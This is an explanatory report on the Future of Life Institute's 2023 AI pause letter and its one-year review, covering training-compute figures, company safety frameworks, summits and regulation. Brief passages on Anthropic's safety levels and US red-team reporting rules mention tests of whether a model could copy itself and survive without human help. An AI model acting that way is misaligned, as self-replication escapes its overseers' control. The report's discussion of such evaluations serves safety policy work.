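# The Future of Life Institute's one-year review of its 2023 AI pause letter

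## What the 2023 letter asked for and what its authors expected

In *The Pause Letter: One year later* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviews the year since FLI published an open letter (the "pause letter") asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit think tank that began work in 2014 and tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its co-founders include Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. By the time of the letter, FLI had backed the European Union's draft AI Act and, at the United Nations, arms control for autonomous weapons.

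GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, prompted the letter. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-4 was the leading frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and people used it mainly through the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced it two weeks before the letter reached the press. Wired's story of 29 March 2023, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, reported that GPT-4 scored highly on many academic tests but still invented facts and made trivial mistakes in logic. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its models in the Bing search engine, and Google had rushed to release a competing chatbot, Bard.

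FLI and its critics both described such models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one. Developers had made each generation stronger largely by training bigger networks on more text, which takes more operations. A developer can also estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas the model's abilities become apparent only afterwards. Compute also requires physical hardware. Tegmark told the news site Semafor, in Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that few companies make the chips and that the sites housing them draw megawatts of power and are visible from space.

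### The demand

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, but it became news on 29 March, when the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2023) reported its publication. FLI later explained that someone had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and that malicious visitors had added false names to the list before its staff were ready to check them. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May, and its page now gives a total of 31,810. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, along with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list of prominent names includes the heads of smaller AI companies such as Stability AI and Conjecture, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executive of OpenAI, whose model set the limit.

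The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and to hold off for six months or longer. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and cover "all key actors", and if companies could not bring it about quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium". The signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or give up AI research in general. Wired immediately pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone could verify a halt, and that governments were unlikely to impose one within six months.

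The drafters based the letter's timing on OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to "limit the rate of growth of compute". They argued that this point had already arrived.

The drafters also wanted AI labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI during the pause, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. The protocols had to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal trials. In a footnote, the drafters cited a much weaker standard as precedent, the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

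Alongside the pause, developers were to work with policymakers on rules and institutions. The drafters listed seven measures as a minimum, in this order:

1. Regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, with the capacity to do the job.
2. Oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large concentrations of computing power.
3. Provenance and watermarking systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models.
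4. A robust system of auditing and certification.
5. Liability for harm that AI causes.
6. Robust public funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption from AI, especially disruption to democracy.

The drafters set no dates for these seven measures and did not say which government should act first. FLI followed the letter with a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April.

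### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The limit was vague. If "powerful" means what a model can do, a lab cannot know whether a training run breaks the limit until the run is over. If it means the size of the network, a lab can train a smaller network for longer on more text and get a better model that still complies.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, describes the pause's scope in two ways. FLI first said the pause would cover models "larger than GPT-4", which suggests model size. Later, responding to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, it said most researchers agreed that the computation used in a training run was a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". This is workable in principle, but FLI named no figure, and OpenAI had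 left GPT-4's training compute out of its technical report, so outsiders could only estimate a threshold based on GPT-4. A fixed threshold would also become less restrictive over time as developers learned to get more from each operation. Tegmark made a version of this point when he told Albergotti that developers were making up for "incredibly lousy software" with far more hardware than the task needed.

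An error in an early version did the letter more immediate damage. In the text that reporters first received, the proposed pause covered systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5. By the evening of 29 March, the magazine had updated its story to match the final wording and noted that the earlier draft contained an error.

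Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video at an event at MIT. "We are not and won't for some time," he said of training GPT-5, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and he complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gizmodo reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" for that reason. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports his more substantial objection, that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues and that the letter had left these out altogether. He had a point, since a limit on new training runs does not cover what a company builds around an existing model.

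Altman's denial also created a problem for FLI. If OpenAI was not training a successor, a pause in April 2023 would have required it only to refrain from starting one. Outsiders could not have distinguished that pause from an ordinary gap between models without a public commitment and some means of checking it.

### What the authors expected

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to FLI's FAQ, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. The best evidence of what the authors expected is therefore what FLI and the people it consulted wrote in the first days after its publication. FLI labeled the FAQ a live document, so some of its wording may have been written after its date.

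FLI wrote that the "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and "instead coordinate on how they can proceed more safely". It also thought that the companies themselves would like a pause but that competitive pressure was holding them back. On this view, each company would prefer that everyone slow down, but none will do so alone for fear that its rivals would overtake it. A public commitment by all of them would remove that fear.

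The argument works only if the companies do rank the outcomes that way. A company that would most like to keep training while its rivals pause has a reason to break the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. FLI's evidence that the companies did rank the outcomes this way was that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had publicly acknowledged the risks and called for regulation. That evidence is thin, because an executive can want rules for the whole industry without wanting to stop. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety director whose research the drafters had cited, argued that good intentions could not withstand the pressure to race and that the companies needed an outside actor to tell them all to stop.

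FLI was more cautious about the seven governance measures, which needed coordination among many parties and would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." It said the letter and the pause could help "channel the political will" for them, and was already pointing to UNESCO, which had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics. The six months applied to the companies, so it would be unfair to hold FLI to that deadline for new regulators or liability law.

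Early evidence also suggests that publicity was part of the purpose. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a blog post from soon after he signed, Bengio wrote that he did so "to alert the public to the need to reduce the acceleration" of AI development. His account carries more weight than an ordinary signatory's because he had advised on the text.

Signatories later emphasized publicity and played down the pause. According to Fortune (2023), Musk told a technology conference in France in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to go on record. On 22 September, six months after the letter's date, Tegmark told Albergotti, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, at a time when many kept quiet for fear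 of looking like Luddites. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that an immediate six-month pause had not been a realistic prospect and that the signatories had proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

These later statements are weaker evidence of intent than the FAQ. By June it was clear that the companies were carrying on, and by September the six months were over. People who campaigned for something and didn't get it have a reason to remember wanting something else, especially something they did get, even if they are sincere. Musk and Häggström can also speak only for themselves, because neither helped draft the letter. Tegmark was in a position to know, but he was speaking in an interview about whether his campaign had worked.

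Still, his account does not contradict the FAQ outright. FLI could have hoped for a pause while thinking it unlikely, and it gave no odds. The letter also included a government moratorium as a fallback, which its drafters would hardly have needed if they had been certain of a voluntary pause. But the early documents are hard to reconcile with the idea that the pause was only ever meant to start a conversation, because in March 2023 FLI argued that the companies could agree to it and gave reasons why they might want to.

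### The six-month review

FLI published its own assessment, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), on 21 September 2023. The companies had not paused, and Aguirre accused them of being "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". FLI now directed its demands mainly at governments. Its recommendations included registration of large accumulations of computing power, rigorous auditing of powerful systems, and licences to deploy such systems, which developers would get only by proving the systems safe, secure and ethical. Licensing was stricter than any of the letter's seven measures, the closest of which was "auditing and certification". Tegmark, speaking to Albergotti, compared the new approach to the regulation of medicines, which companies may not sell until they have satisfied the regulator. He said that if AI companies had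 to meet safety standards first, the standards would themselves cause a pause.

Eight signatories added statements, most of them pleased with the public response and impatient for laws. Bengio welcomed a "groundswell of alarm". Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved to see public officials step up. Tallinn called the reaction "mindblowing" and recalled, a year later, that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known. The psychologist Gary Marcus was the least satisfied, seeing "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws and no major company committed to disclosing its training data.

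The same month, FLI set out in a newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, what it wanted from the AI Safety Summit that the British government was to host on 1 and 2 November. It asked the governments attending to agree on how severe and urgent the risks were, treat them as a global problem, and accept the need for urgent intervention, including binding law. It also warned them against letting technology companies write the legislation.

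Aguirre went further in an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. He was "pretty hopeful" about the British process and now considered it the best bet for "slowing down" AI development, which the reporter noted was a subtle change from a six-month pause. He thought it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading part, and pointed to Beijing's approval process for chatbots as proof that a government can delay a release if it wants to. He called the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies "not nearly up to the task". In the United States he hoped for legislation, which he thought might pass in 2024.

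## What FLI's review said in March 2024 and what it left out

Aguirre's one-year review is an opinion piece of fewer than a thousand words, and he ends it by addressing lawmakers. He starts with the grave risks that the companies' leaders had acknowledged over the year in interviews, joint statements and Senate hearings. He lists mass misinformation, widespread automation, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power.

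The companies did not pause. "If anything they have sped up," he writes, spending vast sums on infrastructure to train larger models. He applauds President Biden's executive order, the British summit at Bletchley and the EU AI Act, but writes that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned". Companies faced almost no legal liability when people used their systems to do harm, such as making deepfake pornography, and they were lobbying against regulation. He concludes that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside."

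This is a good argument because it does not depend on the companies being ignorant of the danger. Their executives had already publicly accepted that the danger was real and carried on, so another warning was unlikely to change much. Aguirre adds that the engineers "do not know what capabilities, or risks, the next generation of AI will have". If that is right, even a well-meaning developer cannot promise that its next training run will be safe.

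He writes that the companies had shown "beyond all doubt" that their primary commitment was to speed and competitive advantage. This goes further than he has proved, because fear of rivals, which FLI blamed in 2023, could also explain their failure to pause. Rules from outside would help in either case, so his conclusion still holds.

### The new list of demands

Aguirre calls the letter's measures "more urgent than ever" and then lists what has to happen. His list differs from the seven measures in the letter.

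| The letter, March 2023 | Aguirre's list, March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dedicated regulatory authorities | Repeated |
| Oversight and tracking of capable systems and computing power | Oversight in general terms, no tracking |
| Provenance and watermarking | Absent |
| Auditing and certification | Independent audits of shared safety protocols, no certification |
| Liability for harm | Repeated, as a call for legislation |
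| Public funding for safety research | Repeated |
| Institutions to cope with disruption | Repeated |
| No equivalent | Cybersecurity standards |

He endorsed the letter's measures in general, which could include the items missing from the list, so their absence does not show that FLI had abandoned them. The new demand for cybersecurity also overlaps with the letter's call for provenance systems, which were meant partly to trace leaked models.

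Aguirre reports that no pause took place but does not expressly renew the request for one of any length. He also leaves out the compute registration and deployment licences that FLI had asked for in September 2023. FLI was still interested in compute, and its staff used the March 2024 newsletter, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?*, to recommend a report commissioned by the US State Department that proposed banning training runs above a certain level of computing power. The proposed ban is closer to the original letter's request than anything on Aguirre's list.

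### The charge against careful companies

Aguirre's harshest passage is about the companies that take safety seriously. He writes that they too are "aggressively experimenting until their experiments become manifestly dangerous, and only then considering a pause". He compares this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff edge. He names no company, but he appears to be criticizing the safety frameworks of late 2023, in which developers set out the test results that would make them add safeguards or stop.

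Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was approaching a level for which the company did not have the security measures ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

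Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) between the warning and the danger, and it would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold. Suppose a model just misses the warning at one test, with a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. By the next test it has four times as much, or two-thirds of the dangerous level, so Anthropic should still catch it in time. "Manifestly dangerous" is therefore an unfair description of the design. But the buffer depends on reliable tests, and Anthropic called the science of such tests "nascent". In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer because it could not say with confidence how large one should be.

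Aguirre's charge fits OpenAI better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, but could keep developing one whose risk was high. In the weapons category, "high" included a model that would enable someone with an introductory biology course to create a biological threat. OpenAI described pausing as the "last resort" and left the decision to its own leadership, which the board could overrule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the document existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high.

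The case for tying a pause to test results came partly from METR, a testing organization then called ARC Evals, which had advised Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that people who fear catastrophe and people who think it too early to worry can both support stopping only where tests find dangerous abilities. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, put the case more briefly in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science." Evan Hubinger of Anthropic welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that it had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to adopt that condition now. This criticism applies to the letter, which set a minimum length for the pause but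 no test for lifting it.

Another argument concerns timing, and Scott Alexander set it out in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of a debate on AI pauses in the autumn of 2023. A pause would be most useful just before models become dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Chips would keep improving during an early pause, so developers might jump ahead all at once when it ended. Alexander concedes that nobody may recognize the right moment, which is also Aguirre's objection.

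FLI and the companies differ mainly over the burden of proof. Under the company frameworks, a developer continues until a test finds a warning sign, whereas FLI wanted developers to be confident that a system was safe before they built it. Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", so FLI's standard would probably have stopped the company's development. Several readers replying to Hubinger argued that tests cover only the problems somebody has thought of.

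But some of the people behind these policies agreed with Aguirre that laws were needed. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind the policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting measures that would often cause temporary pauses.

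Events since then support Aguirre's view that companies would not restrain themselves, though the reason they gave was competitive pressure, as FLI had supposed in 2023. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors at the frontier had strong safety measures that it could not yet match. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

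GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* does, however, credit the frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR had hoped for something like this when it described voluntary policies as practice for regulation.

### Airplanes and reactors

Aguirre offers two precedents for regulation. He writes that the Federal Aviation Administration made air travel convenient while keeping airplanes safe. The 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he blames largely on poor training, standards and procedures, "effectively shuttered" the American nuclear industry. A similar disaster would do the same to the AI industry, so even a developer who cared only about the industry's future should want strict rules.

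One reply to Aguirre is that nuclear regulation itself stopped the reactors. Alexander exaggerates this point when he writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975 because the commission prevented any plant from being built until 2023. The Three Mile Island accident happened while the commission was regulating the industry, and utilities finished dozens of reactors after 1975, mostly ones they had already started. Aguirre's version is also too simple, because orders for new reactors had collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident.

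Alexander's broader point, that regulators tend to err toward restriction and prevent good things along with bad ones, is harder to dismiss. He makes the same complaint about the slow approval of medicines. But he adds that people who think AI might destroy the world may reasonably accept that loss, so his argument works best against those who expect only modest harm.

The analogies to nuclear power and aviation have weaknesses. The United States already had a dedicated nuclear regulator in 1979, but it did not prevent the Three Mile Island meltdown. Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of mid-air collisions, and air safety has improved largely because investigators studied crashes. Aguirre, by contrast, wants rules in place before a disaster, for systems whose abilities he says their makers cannot predict. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for having a regulator, but a poor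 guide to what an AI regulator should check.

### Could narrower systems deliver the benefits?

Aguirre expects AI to bring advances in healthcare, science and productivity, but sees "no reason to believe" that these advances require vastly more powerful and less controllable systems. He would invest instead in "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems that solve specific global challenges". The phrase is confusing because "narrow" normally means the opposite of "general-purpose". He may mean general models of limited power that people apply to particular problems, but he gives no example.

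Some benefits clearly don't need a frontier model. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already useful to biologists. But specialized tools may not be able to deliver everything on his list. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that it expected more dangerous models to also have more powerful beneficial uses, possibly including preventing catastrophes. METR thought that the ability to help develop bioweapons would probably arrive together with abilities valuable to medical research. If so, developers cannot always get the benefit without the danger.

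Aguirre does not consider that giving up advanced AI could also do harm. Alexander guesses that AI has about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that if advanced AI never arrives, the chance of death or severe social decline within a century is more than 50%. He still thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help.

### A weak retrospective

Despite its title, "One year later" contains little retrospection. Aguirre gives no probabilities for what FLI had expected in 2023 or for what he expected next. He does not say which of the letter's demands companies or governments had met. He also does not revisit FLI's "central hope" that companies would coordinate, or ask whether a better-drafted request might have done more. He lists the executive order, the summit and the AI Act as events of the twelve months after the letter and, to his credit, does not argue that the letter caused them.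 However, this leaves readers without FLI's own estimate of what its campaign achieved.

FLI was much more cheerful in its newsletter, telling its 43,000 subscribers that "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum" had developed even without a pause. Directly below Aguirre's passage about the cliff edge, the newsletter included an FLI post from X saying that "far more than we could have predicted" had happened.

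Governments could have done more than FLI expected and still have fallen behind the technology. Aguirre writes much the same in the review: "Regulatory progress has been made, but the technology has advanced faster." But the newsletter is the better evidence of how FLI thought the year compared with its expectations, though it too gives no figures for those expectations.

### From a pause to a prohibition

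FLI later asked for something much stronger than a six-month halt. On 22 October 2025, it released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Russell, who also signed this statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

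The statement partly addresses Hubinger's complaint because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, whereas the letter set only a minimum length for the pause. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how a regulator would recognize superintelligence before anyone trained it. FLI now counts 134,015 signatures on the statement, more than four times the pause letter's total.

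FLI published a poll alongside it, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, but someone can reject unregulated development and still want a regulated race.

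FLI and its allies repeated the conditional prohibition as one of 33 principles in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. A coalition that included churches, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive groups had met in New Orleans in January to settle the text. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, which leaves them room to differ on details. The principles include off-switches for powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The declaration restores labels for AI-generated content, which were missing from Aguirre's 2024 list, but not tracking of computing power.

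By 2026, FLI was appealing to voters as well as lawmakers. Its announcement of the declaration, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), also described an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, already running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

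## How the letter's demands fared with companies and governments

Aguirre was right that the companies had not paused. No developer announced a halt in the year after the letter, and no government imposed one. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train AI models, lists at least eight language models from that year that took 10²⁵ operations or more to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵.

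| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ operations) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
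| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | March 2024 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only Gemini Ultra clearly used more training compute than GPT-4. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so at least part of the run fell within the six-month pause FLI had asked for. The other figures are rough. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their test scores, and when it tried that method on models whose compute was known, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, Claude 3 Opus could have used between a third and 1.7 times GPT-4's compute.

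Most of these companies were catching up with OpenAI. If the letter's limit referred to GPT-4's training compute, a pause would certainly have stopped one project in the table, but most of the others could have continued. If it referred to ability, Claude 3 Opus also exceeded it, since Anthropic reported better scores than GPT-4's on most of the standard benchmarks.

Developers soon went from catching up with GPT-4 to surpassing its training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and it estimated that 14 of them, from seven developers, used more compute than GPT-4. The largest was Grok-3, at about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Its developer is xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, less than four months after he signed the letter.

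### What OpenAI would have had to give up

If OpenAI had promised on 1 April 2023 to train nothing larger than GPT-4 until 1 October, it could probably have kept that promise without changing any release dates. Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start soon. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, used about as much compute as GPT-4. The first OpenAI model with a clearly higher compute estimate is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was released in May 2024, seven months after the promise would have expired. OpenAI could also have used the six months to buy chips, gather data and run small experiments for its next model, because the letter restricted only large training runs.

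Google, which was behind OpenAI, would have had to stop work on Gemini Ultra. A pause would therefore have set Google back far more than OpenAI, whose GPT-4 had prompted the letter.

This makes the letter's demand a poor test of restraint, since OpenAI might have met it without changing its plans. A better test would have required each lab to declare its planned training runs first, so that outsiders could measure any delay. Even this example relies on Altman's word, and he denied only that OpenAI was training GPT-5. The company may have had other large, undisclosed runs.

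### Did the companies speed up?

Aguirre's claim that the companies had "if anything" sped up is harder to confirm. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training a frontier model, at cloud rental prices, grew 2.6 times a year (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.2). At that rate the cost rises about 60% in six months, which gives some idea of how much growth a pause might have postponed. Cloud prices overstate what developers pay, since most own their chips or rent them under private agreements, but another method gave a similar growth rate.

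The trend goes back to 2016, however, so it shows that the companies kept up an already very fast pace, not that they accelerated after the letter. Aguirre's statement that they had not slowed down was well supported.

### Reporting rules in the United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a very large model or intended to. The company had to disclose:

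- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how it kept them from thieves
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon or copy itself.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and power. Together, these rules came closer than any other government action that year to the letter's second measure, tracking capable systems and large concentrations of computing power.

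But the order's reporting rules applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The general threshold is almost five times GPT-4's compute and twice Gemini Ultra's, so no model in the table above reached it. For clusters, the threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days and repeat GPT-4's training in two and a half days, although real training runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Aguirre correctly said that the order directed developers to share their safety tests, but he did not mention that the models then on sale fell below the threshold. The rules also did not let officials stop a training run or a release because of the results.

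President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from NIST, the federal standards agency. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released a month later. The threshold therefore never applied to a publicly known model after its release, though xAI probably did much of the training while it still had to report its plans. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, so the order would have covered much of the frontier by now.

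In June 2026, Trump issued a new order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The arrangement is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that officials cannot approve or block a launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House settled the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Outsiders therefore could not check what the government was testing for.

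Aguirre hoped that Congress might legislate in 2024, but it did not. The closest attempt that year was in California, where legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. California and New York have since passed narrower laws.

Congress is now more active on AI, and committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators want to go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would be the closest American equivalent to the government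 moratorium in the letter, though it would apply to releasing models rather than training them.

The Senate draft and a bipartisan House draft could also weaken regulation, because both would override state AI laws. The House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrides the states and then sets weak federal rules, AI companies could end up with fewer obligations than they have today.

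### Bletchley and the summits after it

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks were international. FLI had asked governments to acknowledge both points before the summit.

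It had also asked them to accept the need for binding law, but they did not. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities. They set no compute threshold, deadline or penalty and did not mention a pause. Aguirre's summary that 28 countries committed to cooperate is fair.

A smaller group made more specific plans on the second day. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI supported testing the next models before and after release. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested the models. China, which Aguirre had wanted in a leading role, did not take part in the session.

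Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and its first task was to have its methods ready for the models due in 2024. The government told Parliament that its achievements also included the safety policies it had encouraged companies to publish and a scientific report that Bengio would lead. The institute was a real step toward the independent scrutiny the letter called for. But companies could decline to cooperate, and the letter had called for outside oversight of a model's design and training as well as tests of the finished product.

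Chambers (2023) reported plans for two further meetings, in South Korea and France. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This was the closest the industry came to a joint promise to pause. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

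On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, all of which overlap with the letter's demands.

### The EU AI Act

Aguirre considered the AI Act perhaps the most significant achievement of the year. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, nine days before his review, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. He wrote only that the Parliament had passed it, because it was not yet law. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lawyer-linguists still had to check the text and the Council, which represents the member states, had to endorse it. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the Council of the EU later noted, and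 its provisions apply in stages.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The summary requirement partly addresses Gary Marcus's complaint in September 2023 that no major company would commit to disclosing its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out these duties, which extend to risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

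Chapter V of the European Union's AI Act, *General-purpose AI models*, places a model in the stricter category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about half of GPT-4's compute and a tenth of Biden's threshold, so the Act covers nearly every model the letter could have applied to. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed this line by the end of 2028. The European Commission can change the threshold and may have to, since many of those models will be far from the frontier by then.

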